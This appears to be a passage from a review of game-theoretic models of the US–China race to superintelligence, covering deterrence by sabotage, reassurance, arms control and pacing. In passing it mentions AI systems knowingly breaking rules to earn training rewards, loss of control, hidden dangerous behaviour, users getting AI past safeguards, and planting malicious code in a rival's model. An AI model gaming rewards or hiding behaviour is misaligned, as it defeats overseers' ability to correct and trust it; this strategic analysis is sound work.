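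In the simplified case, both states get 0 if neither deploys, which is better than −60. Let q be A's estimate of the chance that B will deploy if A doesn't. Waiting is worth −100q to A, so A should deploy only if q is above 60%. If the loss from a catastrophe were 2,000, A should deploy only if q was above 96%. The size of that loss is irrelevant to A's choice only if A is certain that B will deploy, and if A has any doubt, a large enough loss makes waiting the better choice.

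Fear of defeat, by contrast, gives A more reason to deploy. If losing the race to a working system lowered A's payoff by 100 instead of 0, A should deploy once q passed 40%.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models two countries that each choose between a careful pace and a faster one that puts less effort into reducing risk. If they choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of getting AGI first. If either chooses the faster pace, both bear an expected loss c.

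Suppose that being first is worth 100, being second is worth nothing, and a careful country has a 20% chance of beating one that hurries. A's payoffs are then:

| | c = 20 | c = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 50 | 50 |
| Only A hurries | 60 | 40 |
| Only B hurries | 0 | −20 |
| Both hurry | 30 | 10 |

When c is 20, A does better by hurrying, whatever B does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 40, A does best by being careful if B is careful and by hurrying if B hurries. This is a coordination game with two equilibria, and both countries prefer the careful one. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game when c is greater than (0.5 − x)(V₁ − V₂), which is 30 here. In this formula, x is a careful country's chance of beating one that hurries, and V₁ and V₂ are the values of coming first and second.

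If B hurries, though, A gains 30 by hurrying too, whether c is 20 or 40. As in Tan's game, c then has no effect on the choice, so in both models a state does better to race if its rival is definitely racing. Tan attributes the models' different conclusions to timing, since the RAND model describes the choice before a race begins and the preemption game describes a race already under way.

Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose again each period whether to hurry, until AGI arrives. Suppose each threatens to hurry from then on if the other ever does, and ordinary AI progress brings the same benefits at either pace. On their formula, this threat can keep both careful even when c is only 20, as long as AGI has less than a two-thirds chance of arriving before the other side can respond. Restraint is therefore hardest to maintain when progress is fast or rivals are slow to notice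 cheating. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), finds that repeated play makes the competition worse, but that adding risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post, gives a formula for how likely catastrophe must be before restraint becomes an equilibrium. If catastrophe is k times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a coordination game once the chance of catastrophe passes 1 ÷ (1 + k). That threshold is 10% when k is 9 and 1% when k is 99. In the simplified case, k is only 2 and the threshold is 30% after including the cost of deploying, well below the 50% risk. The formula assumes that only the winner's AI matters. If the loser's system could also cause a catastrophe later, a high enough risk would make both sides hold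 back whatever the other did.

### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against a race to superintelligence using the assumptions of those who support it. People who want the United States to race usually believe that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that China understands this. If they are right, China has a motive for preventive war. If Chinese spies can steal the research, the United States loses its lead, and if they can't, China has more reason to attack.

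A system that could defeat every other military would also be extremely dangerous if its makers lost control of it. To stay ahead of rivals with their own AI, it would probably have to improve very quickly, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even if its makers kept control, the few people in charge would have enough power to threaten American democracy. Katzke and Futerman conclude that two well-informed states would both prefer restraint. In their example, each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back unless it thinks its rival is at least 89% likely to race.

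The 89% figure depends heavily on the value of 10 assigned to mutual restraint. If that value were only 3, a state should race once it thought its rival was more likely than not to race. The argument is also weaker for a government that wants a useful lead but doesn't expect a decisive one, or that thinks it can control the system. Katzke and Futerman give an example of the second case. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. The United States will then build superintelligence if it considers a Chinese system as bad as an uncontrolled one.

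Rendall and colleagues describe a similar problem, which they call the "triple risk": a state in a race might lose to its rival, provoke a war, or lose control of its own AI. The first two risks are familiar from older arms races. The third means that winning the race no longer guarantees a state's security.

Rendall and colleagues also respond to Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 argument that racing can make AI safer because a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on safety when safety mattered most. They object that this assumes China would not attack first and that Washington would choose to use its lead this way. The last of the main models is useful for examining Aschenbrenner's argument because it treats the leader and the laggard separately.

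### Leader and laggard

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve each state's own interest. (Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium.) In their model, each state can either pause, which carries no risk of causing a catastrophe, or race. Racing makes a state more likely to finish first, but a state that races and finishes first has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe.

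The table gives the equilibria their formulas imply when the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about what building superintelligence requires. The ranges are for the harm from a catastrophe, in multiples of the value of a safe win. The left column is the leader's chance of finishing first if both states choose the same policy.

| Leader's chance | Both race | Both race or both pause | Only the laggard races | Both pause |
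|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no lead) | below 1.6 | 1.6–8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8–4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 88% | below 1.4 | never | 1.4–3.6 | above 3.6 |

When the states are level and a catastrophe would be five times as bad as a safe win is good, they face a coordination problem like the one in the RAND report. If a catastrophe would be more than 8.9 times as bad, each would pause even if the other raced. This can't happen in Tan's game, where a state's restraint does nothing to reduce the risk. Here, a state that pauses while its equal races still has an 18% chance of finishing first, which lowers the overall risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%. If the catastrophe is bad enough, that reduction is worth more to the state than a better chance of winning.

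The bottom row gives Aschenbrenner's argument some support, but a large lead makes only the leader more careful. If a catastrophe would be twice as bad as a safe win is good, a leader with an 88% chance of winning pauses, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard then races, since hurrying is its only real chance, and it may finish first with an unsafe system.

Uncertainty about how to build superintelligence makes pausing easier, because hurrying does less to improve a state's odds. Doubling that uncertainty lowers the thresholds for equal states from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2.

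These numbers shouldn't be taken as forecasts. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely, and the same figure also determines how much speed a state gains by racing. "Pause" is a little misleading, because somebody in the model always builds superintelligence, even when both states pause. Pausing in the model is closer to very careful development than to a ban.

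### Evidence on the assumptions

The models differ mainly in how much one side's restraint reduces the total risk. In Tan's model it doesn't reduce the risk at all, because the rival deploys an equally dangerous system. In the RAND model it helps only if the rival holds back too, and in the moratorium model it helps a little even if the rival races. If one side thinks its rival is less careful, its own restraint makes things worse.

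So it matters a great deal whether the rival will go ahead anyway. Tan points out that the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning of catastrophe, as the preemption game predicts. But a coordination game also has an equilibrium in which both sides race, so the speed-up fits both models. A government's response to good evidence that its rival had slowed down would be more informative. Tan expects that a leader would then start weighing the risks again, if it could verify that the rival was far from deploying. As the rival got close, the incentive to rush would return.

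Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people associated with the United States created almost all of the narrative that China is racing. The American government has also been inconsistent, letting Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. However, Roussel and colleagues note that the head of Alibaba announced a plan to reach superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion. A company's plan is weaker evidence of a race than a secret state programme would be, but the rival that deploys superintelligence could still be a company.

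More developers also mean more chances for a mistake. If five developers could each deploy a dangerous system, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, there would be a 41% chance that at least one would deploy.

Researchers can more easily study whether the winner takes everything. If the state that comes second in the simplified case gets 40% of the value of a working system, perhaps by copying it, then deploying first and letting the rival deploy are both worth −80, and the incentive to go first disappears. Evidence that followers catch up within months, as they have so far, therefore weakens the case for racing, while evidence of a lasting lead would strengthen it. The case also depends on whether a winner could dominate other nuclear powers. Abraham and colleagues add that the second country might do better than the first by learning from the first one's work.

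Most of the models assume that haste makes catastrophe more likely. There is some evidence that competition reduces precautions. Tan cites OpenAI's 2024 decision to disband its team for controlling superintelligence after both of the team's leaders resigned. Rendall and colleagues cite recent cases of AI systems knowingly breaking rules to earn rewards in training, which makes loss of control more plausible but doesn't show that slower development would prevent it. To show that, researchers would need to compare systems of similar ability that received different amounts of safety work, and see whether the extra work removed the dangerous behaviour or only made it harder to detect. Abraham and colleagues note that haste could also cause small accidents that turn the public against AI and slow the country that hurried.

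Finally, leaders act on the risk they perceive. Roussel and colleagues think perceived risk is rising, and they cite the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, the government institutes for AI safety that followed, and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Rendall and colleagues see little sign of this in the current American government. They quote President Trump as saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and say the administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would have the right goals.

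Worry alone wouldn't be enough to slow the race, because every threshold depends on how bad the catastrophe would be relative to the value of winning. According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more, yet their companies keep building. They may expect others to build anyway, trust themselves more than their rivals, or value success very highly. A commenter on the post suggests that a leader might value success so highly because they hope superintelligence would cure ageing in time to benefit them.

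A serious accident that most people survived would be a good test of these models because they predict different responses. In the RAND and moratorium models, the accident could turn a race into a coordination problem if it convinced both governments that a catastrophe would be much worse than they had thought. Tan expects it to change little unless governments also change what each side stands to gain or lose, for example by agreeing to share the benefits. Tan's model implies that both sides would speed up if each blamed the accident on the other's carelessness.

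## Can threats of sabotage or promises of restraint keep the peace?

A state that expects its rival to race usually does better by racing too, so restraint depends on changing what each side expects. B could threaten to sabotage any project that A might use to dominate it, or A could credibly promise never to use its AI that way.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call deterrence by threat of sabotage Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that if A gets close to superintelligence and keeps control of the system, A can dominate B, and if A loses control, B is in as much danger as A. B will therefore sabotage the project before A finishes it. If A knows this, it has little reason to try.

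B can choose from a ladder of measures, each more visible and more dangerous than the one before:

1. spying on the developers' messages, devices and buildings
2. covert sabotage, such as stealing a model, spoiling a training run or making chips fail more often
3. open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants
4. missile strikes or other physical attacks on the same targets
5. wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI

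Hendrycks and colleagues offer MAIM as both a prediction and a policy. The prediction is that great powers are already in this position, because nobody can hide or fully protect a giant data centre. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building it above ground and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders or hackers could still get in.

The policy is to preserve this mutual vulnerability deliberately. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences so that each would stay vulnerable to the other. States could similarly agree not to fortify their largest AI projects. They could also tell each other what would provoke each step on the escalation ladder, build data centres far from cities, and admit inspectors who can tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary commercial service. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the standoff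 would hold until states could verify safer arrangements, but they don't want it to last for decades.

Oscar Delaney of IAPS breaks the prediction into three steps. He thinks there is a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, he sees a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months. Given both, he puts the chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war at 60%. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three steps hold. These estimates are one researcher's judgements, but even 80% at every step would give only 51%.

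### When does a threat of sabotage deter?

For the threat to work, five things have to be true:

- A and B both know roughly where the line is, and B can see when A crosses it.
- B has time to act.
- B's attack would stop the project or set it back far enough.
- A believes that B would really attack.
- A expects B to leave it alone if it stays behind the line.

*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses a similar checklist and concludes that MAIM falls short on several counts. MIRI wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. The last condition comes from Schelling, who pointed out that threatening to shoot someone if they take another step works only if they believe you won't shoot if they stop.

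Suppose an ordinary AI programme is worth 30 to A and a successful bid for dominance is worth 100. If B never attacks ordinary programmes, it has to stop more than 70% of bids to make the ordinary programme the better choice for A. If B sometimes attacks ordinary programmes by mistake, it has to stop an even larger share of bids.

| Bids for dominance that B stops | Ordinary programmes that B wrecks by mistake | Value to A of an ordinary programme | Value to A of a bid |
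|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | none | 30 | 20 |
| 80% | 40% | 18 | 20 |
| 60% | none | 30 | 40 |
| 95% | 40% | 18 | 5 |

In the second row, B stops four out of five bids, but A still does better by making a bid because staying behind the line protects A so poorly.

### Where is the line?

Hendrycks and colleagues would draw the line at what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year.

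MIRI objects that developers approach this point in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. For example, the share of short research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed doubled between March and October 2026, but China could not have picked out a particular day and announced that the company had crossed a line. A model built to write software will also be good at AI research, even if its makers didn't intend that, and its makers can improve it further after training.

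Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested the threshold by taking down the power grid. IAPS gives the example of Russian aircraft and drones near NATO countries. Nobody has said exactly what would get one shot down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew they would never be shot down.

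These examples show that vague threats can prevent large, sudden acts. They give less reason to think such threats can prevent gradual ones, since Russia can still test NATO with small incursions, and AI research advances mostly by small steps.

B could draw the line much earlier. MIRI suggests limits on making advanced chips or on gathering them in large data centres, which outsiders can observe more easily than research. But these limits would rule out a lot of useful AI. If they cut the value of A's permitted programme from 30 to 15, B would have to stop more than 85% of bids instead of 70%.

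MIRI also finds the policy circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage would give B the leverage to demand inspections, but B needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. B could threaten something else until A let inspectors in, but that would look a lot like blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that B can start by spying, because security at most AI companies is remarkably lax. That answer is reasonable for now, but it means better security at AI companies would make MAIM less stable.

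### Would sabotage come in time, and would it work?

MIRI worries that a recursion could be over before anyone responded. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have it taking months or years. B's chance of noticing in time depends heavily on how long it takes. Suppose B has a 20% chance each month of noticing the recursion, and then needs two months to confirm what it saw and prepare an attack. If the recursion takes a year, B has an 89% chance of noticing in time. That chance falls to 59% if the recursion takes six months, and to 20% if it takes three. Even if B's attacks never fail, only the first of these is above the 70% it needs.

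Threats of sabotage might well fail to keep the peace, because sabotage may not stop a rival's AI project. Developers watch training runs closely and can go back to a saved copy if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, according to an essay from MIRI. In tabletop exercises about superintelligence, players representing the United States and China have often sabotaged each other's projects. This slowed both of them down but didn't stop AI development in any exercise the essay's author had seen.

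Even a delay can change who leads. If A is six months ahead of B and sabotage delays it by eight months, B takes the lead. But A can sabotage B in return, and once both have lost eight months, A is six months ahead again. Mutual sabotage could therefore give the world more time without changing who wins.

IAPS suggests a subtler attack that involves no explosions. B could hide malicious code in A's model, or just claim to have done so. A might then be afraid to let the model run its weapons, and would lose much of the military advantage it was racing for. The claim alone might be enough if A couldn't disprove it.

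How well physical attacks would work depends on the target. Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind one enormous project, such as a government compound in the desert. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller considers the American AI industry as a whole and thinks crippling it would take much more than a few small strikes. MAIM is more plausible if the most advanced research needs a single huge data centre than if a dozen companies are nearly as far along.

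### Would B dare?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that B would carry out its threat. In 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China's leaders might decide that possible domination by an American AI was better than a real chance of nuclear war. It would also be unusual to fire missiles at another country's data centres in response to AI training, which is a normal commercial activity.

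Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change once governments understand the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They consider sabotage to be self-defence against a rival whose bid for total dominance is itself an act of aggression.

Suppose B would lose 50 if A succeeded and 1,000 in a nuclear war. B should then accept up to a 5% risk of war for sabotage that was certain to work, but no more than 2.5% for sabotage with an even chance of working. B therefore has good reason to start low on the ladder, where the risk is small. IAPS adds that climbing step by step would show A that B was serious.

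But low-risk attacks make poor warnings. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, and Hendrycks and colleagues count this as an advantage because it hides the saboteur's work. If A thinks it has a software bug, it will fix the bug and carry on. An attack meant as a warning has to be recognisable as an attack, and then A may retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM doesn't depend on knowing who the attacker is, since a project that will probably fail is unattractive whoever wrecks it. That is true when A is deciding whether to start a project, but A can't negotiate an end to the attacks without knowing who is behind them.

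### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack. Under MAIM, B acts before A has harmed it, to stop A from getting the capability.

A threat of sabotage is in one way easier to believe than a threat of retaliation. Once A's missiles have destroyed B's cities, retaliation won't bring them back, so strategists have long worried that B would have little reason to carry it out. Sabotage protects B directly. But B has to act on a forecast, and it may be wrong about what A is building, how soon A will finish, or what A would do with it.

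MAIM can also put B under more time pressure than nuclear deterrence does. If B's submarines can survive a first strike, B can wait to make sure that an alarm is real. Under MAIM, B may lose its only chance to act if it waits. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, including an unmistakable line, clear attribution and retaliation that almost certainly succeeds. They conclude that MAIM lacks four of the seven and may lack the other three.

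Hendrycks and Khoja think this is the wrong test. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which didn't depend on retaliation either. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether China or the United States would attack the other. Some earlier attacks on nuclear programmes also drove them into hiding, where they were harder to sabotage.

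Their best argument is that most of these dangers exist with or without MAIM. Rival states will spy on each other's AI projects and prepare to disrupt them anyway, so it would be safer if they had discussed in advance what might provoke an attack. This is a good argument for holding talks and building data centres away from cities, but a weaker one for leaving those data centres vulnerable, the part of the policy that A would find hardest to accept.

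### Making AI harder to attack

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend nearly the opposite. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough that attacking it would achieve little, and to develop ways of countering an adversary's fast-changing AI weapons. Their aim is to avoid a disaster during the race, however it goes, and to keep as many options open as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

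Suppose A runs all its most important research in one data centre. An attack that destroys the building stops the work. If A instead spreads the work equally over five sites and an attack destroys two, A keeps 60% of its capacity. B would be risking a war for a modest delay, and may decide not to attack.

Resilience works less well if B thinks A is about to dominate it, because making A's industry harder to attack does not reduce B's fear of what A will do with its AI. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war once it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' models. It might also attack early, before A had finished spreading out its data centres.

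The other half of the strategy could ease that fear if B adopted it too. The better B can withstand AI-enabled weapons, the less A gains by getting them first. In the province example, a rise in A's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.8 caused a war, but a rise to 0.7 did not. Better defences might let B limit the rise to 0.7 without sabotaging A's data centres.

In Kreps and colleagues, Mueller sorts the ways of preventing such attacks into three groups:

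| Approach | What it involves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Protect and pre-empt (denial) | Hiding, hardening and duplicating AI facilities, or striking the attacker's weapons first | Costs a lot in advance, and the attacker can look for whatever is still exposed |
| Threaten and respond (punishment) | Promising retaliation that outweighs the benefits of attacking | Hard to believe if the attack was small or its source is unclear |
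| Reassure and reward | Making peace more attractive through openness, shared technology or other benefits | Rivals may doubt that the benefits or good intentions will last |

Protection deters only if attacking takes effort or carries risk. If B can launch a cyberattack with almost no effort or risk, even a tiny chance of success makes it worth trying. Threatening equal damage to B's own AI projects may not deter it either, because a state that is losing the race might welcome an exchange that sets both sides back.

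The approaches can also conflict. A can't protect its data centres from attack and also leave them vulnerable to reassure B, and Mueller doubts that the United States could make its large, privately owned AI industry vulnerable enough to reassure China even if it tried. Striking B's weapons first would certainly undermine reassurance too. But better ways of tracing cyberattacks would help with punishment without undermining the other approaches. Persuading AI companies to stop exaggerating the military power that AGI will bring would also help without creating such a conflict, although the companies have strong financial reasons to keep exaggerating.

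Mueller includes rewards because a government compares attacking with not attacking, and may attack when both look terrible. Japan went to war with the United States in 1941 despite poor odds because its leaders thought the alternative was slow defeat. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, likewise favours restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war.

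### Can the leader promise restraint?

Hendrycks and Khoja say that states cannot trust a rival not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest ask how a state could earn that trust. They want the United States to find ways to show that it would not threaten other countries' survival, even if its AI made doing so easy. This is a commitment problem, because other countries would have to believe now that the United States will show restraint once it is strong.

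One difficulty with promises of restraint is the power-shift problem, in which penalties that would restrain A today may be trivial once A is far more powerful. A trillion-dollar fine matters much less to an economy that has grown a hundredfold, and a country that dominates the world may no longer care what others think of it. American voters also might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if breaking it turned out well.

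The type-shift problem is that A may change. A government that sincerely intends restraint can lose an election, or its intentions can change once it has the power to do as it likes. If each election had a 10% chance of bringing in leaders who would use AI to dominate others, the chance of getting such leaders at least once would be 19% over two elections and 27% over three.

A can try to show its intentions by accepting a cost. Patell and Guest compare four ways of doing this.

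| Kind of signal | When A pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Spending heavily on research into making AI obey its rules |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Keeping up that spending every year |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it gets the money back by keeping its promise | Assets held by a third country |

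Sunk and instalment costs, which are standard ways of showing resolve in a crisis, don't work here as signals of restraint. Suppose dominating B would be worth 50 to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained one, and a preventive war would cost either kind of A 20. If A can avoid the war by spending 10, both kinds will spend it, so B learns nothing. If A must spend 30, the restrained kind would rather have the war, but the aggressive kind would still spend it because it expects to be 20 ahead after dominating B. A more expensive signal is therefore more likely to come from an aggressive state.

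Tying hands and reducible costs can work because they change what A wants to do later. If A would lose 60 by attacking B, even an aggressive A would not attack, and B wouldn't need to know whether A was aggressive. But it is hard to find something worth 60 to a country that can have almost anything. Patell and Guest suggest prized historical artefacts, since AI can't make more of them.

Computer chips are perhaps more practical. A could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If A attacked B, the host country could destroy the chips. A might try to seize them first, but it would then have to attack two countries at once.

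A might also gain less from domination than B fears. IAPS points out that even a country certain to win could lose time and trade, and face some risk to its own cities, if it overthrew a rival government. A smaller penalty would then be enough to deter A.

### Taking the option away

A more ambitious idea is for A to make itself unable to attack. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. A might build AI systems that lack the most threatening abilities, or that refuse to help anyone violate another country's sovereignty.

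Nobody can yet do this reliably. Users regularly get AI systems to do things that their developers tried to prevent. B would also need to know that A had no secret systems without the safeguard, that nobody had removed it from the known ones, and that these systems wouldn't help build successors that lacked it. Useful research could still lead to new weapons. And if A did manage to make its AI's behaviour permanent, it might be unable to correct a dangerous mistake.

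Weapons might be easier to restrict than general-purpose AI. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. They would have to make up most of A's arsenal and correctly detect whether an attack had begun, even if either side tried to deceive them. A weapon that switches itself off outside a certain area would be simpler, because it only has to detect its own location.

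Another possibility is an automatic penalty, such as a lock on A's military data centres if A strikes first. Under a somewhat similar provision in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, UN sanctions would return if one party reported a serious violation, unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But a false alarm could disarm an innocent A, so larger penalties would require stronger evidence.

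Until such things exist, A has to rely on ordinary politics to restrain itself. Congress could demand a say before any first strike, or limit the secrecy around AI weapons. The wording of such laws would matter, because an attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. One bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and were expected to last more than a week. Patell and Guest think several such measures together could reassure B more than any one of them, although B might also learn from new rules about AI weapons that the weapons were coming.

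### Why uncertainty can make reassurance easier

Few of these measures would be enough if B were sure that A was about to gain total superiority and wanted to use it. But governments are rarely that sure. B may doubt that total superiority is possible, that A will get it, or that A would use it to destroy B's independence.

Suppose B would lose 20 from a preventive war and 100 from being dominated. In Patell and Guest's model, B then attacks only if it thinks the chance of domination is above 20%. If B considers each of its three doubts a coin toss, that chance is 12.5%, so it doesn't attack. If the first two are coin tosses, A only has to persuade B that there is at least a 20% chance it won't abuse its power to prevent an attack.

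Reassuring B becomes harder and more urgent as A gets closer to total superiority. If B becomes 90% sure that such superiority is possible and 90% sure that A will get it, B will attack unless it puts the chance that A would abuse that power below about 25%. A would therefore do better to start reassuring B early, while B is still unsure of either.

A's promise may not have to last forever either. If B expects to catch up in five years, it needs to trust A only for that long.

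### Sharing the gains

A could also make coming second less bad, which might make both sides more willing to develop carefully. In the version of the RAND race model where the winner gets 100 and the loser gets nothing, careful development by both sides is an equilibrium only if hurrying brings an expected loss above 30. If the winner kept 60 and gave the loser 40, that threshold would fall to 6, because each country would have much less to gain by coming first.

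The winner may keep everything, so B is more likely to trust an arrangement that starts before anyone has won, such as each country owning part of the other's AI companies or supplying something the other can't easily replace. Even then, A could seize B's share if it were powerful enough. Mueller notes that rewards tend to work best when they continue over time and depend on good behaviour, which gives each side something to lose at every stage. But sharing the technology itself may help a rival build the weapons A is worried about.

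Sharing benefits that neither side would use as a weapon is easier to justify. If American AI cured diseases in China as well, Beijing would have one more reason not to bomb the data centres, though that alone probably wouldn't outweigh a fear of conquest.

### Cartels and inspections

Formal arms control would give both sides firmer guarantees than goodwill, but it requires inspections. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that states often fail to agree because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating would also reveal too much about their defences. Suppose avoiding an arms race is worth 10 to A, but effective inspections would expose secrets worth 12. A would refuse the agreement even if it didn't intend to cheat. If a better inspection method reduced the loss from exposure to 3, A would agree.

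AI makes this trade-off unusually difficult. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe say in Kreps and colleagues that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control, because the same software can run a warehouse or direct a swarm of drones. Inspectors who examine an advanced AI model might learn how the country fights and how its companies make money, whereas inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about the rest of a country's armed forces.

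Nuclear inspectors can also use physical measurements to check compliance, but there is no comparable test for what an AI model will do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, but a 1987 treaty had banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads.

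Chips are easier, since they are physical objects. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest making them report their location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, with cameras in data centres to confirm the chips are still there. They also imagine an AI inspector that could examine secret code and report only whether it broke the rules. That might reduce the exposure from 12 to 3, but both sides would have to trust the inspector, and neither would want to use the other's.

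Vaynman and Volpe, who have given up on controlling AI as a whole, propose a cartel of leading states and companies to keep military AI recognisably different from civilian AI. The cartel would use digital markings, separate hardware or special safety rules. States have separated similar technologies before. Nuclear missiles and the rockets that launch satellites started out alike, but by the 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the satellite launchers were still above ground.

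The cartel could deny military AI to countries that didn't follow its rules. Companies would also have reasons to join. The American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because staying outside it could have cost companies $600 million a year in sales. A government that buys a lot of AI could put similar pressure on its suppliers.

Markings would identify the systems of members who complied, but wouldn't reveal an unmarked system in a secret data centre. Vaynman and Volpe accept that their cartel would work only if nobody could gain much by cheating briefly. It therefore suits a world where the leading countries stay close in capability and no breakthrough is decisive. If one country could secretly gain a decisive lead, the cartel would probably collapse when the other members most needed it.

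### Slowing the shift itself

The last approach is to give everyone more time. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which urged the American government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. In November, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, set out a more detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He doesn't support a general pause, but he wants outside testing, government evaluators inside AI companies and a legal power to stop risky training. He also proposes that companies wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

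A fixed wait between AI generations matters most when progress is fastest. If each generation doubles A's strength and normally takes six months, a three-month wait extends that to nine. Two smaller states that together have one and a half times A's strength would then have a little over five months before A matched them, instead of three and a half. If automated research cut each generation to one month, the same wait would extend that to four months, making progress four times slower.

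A slower shift can still lead to war if governments care enough about the distant future, but it would make most of the other remedies easier. It would give B more time to notice a recursion, spread out its forces or negotiate. Inspectors would have longer to develop better methods, and a follower would have longer to catch up.

That last benefit is also why A might refuse. If B is four months behind and only A waits three months, A's lead shrinks to one month. Under Amodei's plan, American companies would have to wait, but Chinese companies wouldn't unless their government agreed to something similar. If it did, each government would want proof that the other's companies weren't secretly using their newest model to build the next one, which is much harder to check than the number of chips in a building.

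## Is chess a good guide to this kind of contest?

People debating the effects of a large lead in AI often turn to chess. Some say it shows that a much cleverer opponent wins whatever anyone does, and others that enough extra pieces beat any amount of cleverness. Chess engines have been much stronger than any human for about two decades, so people can test both claims.

The comparison between chess and war is much older than AI. *The "Games" War Theorists Play* (Tocchet, 1997) quotes the American official Paul Nitze, who in 1956 called nuclear weapons "atomic queens". They might never capture anything, but their position would still affect which pawns could safely advance.

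### What the rules settle in advance

Chess has two players who take turns, and both can see the whole board. They start with identical armies of sixteen pieces, and the rules fix how each piece moves. A player can strengthen their army only by getting a pawn to the far side of the board, where it turns into a better piece. The game involves no chance, and one player's win is the other's loss.

In any game like chess, either White can force a win, or Black can, or each can force at least a draw. Experts generally think chess is a draw with perfect play. John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, thought such games were a poor model of life. According to Jacob Bronowski's *The Ascent of Man* (1973), von Neumann told him that chess was a form of computation, since every position has a right answer, whereas real life consists of bluffing and guessing what the other person thinks you will do.

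Von Neumann preferred poker, where the players' hidden cards make bluffing worthwhile. Suppose there is 100 in the pot and a player bets another 100. The opponent must pay 100 to call, for a chance to win 200, so calling gains nothing on average if one bet in three is a bluff. The player should therefore bluff once for every two bets with a strong hand. Chess players can disguise their plans, but they can't bluff about which pieces they have because both players see the whole board.

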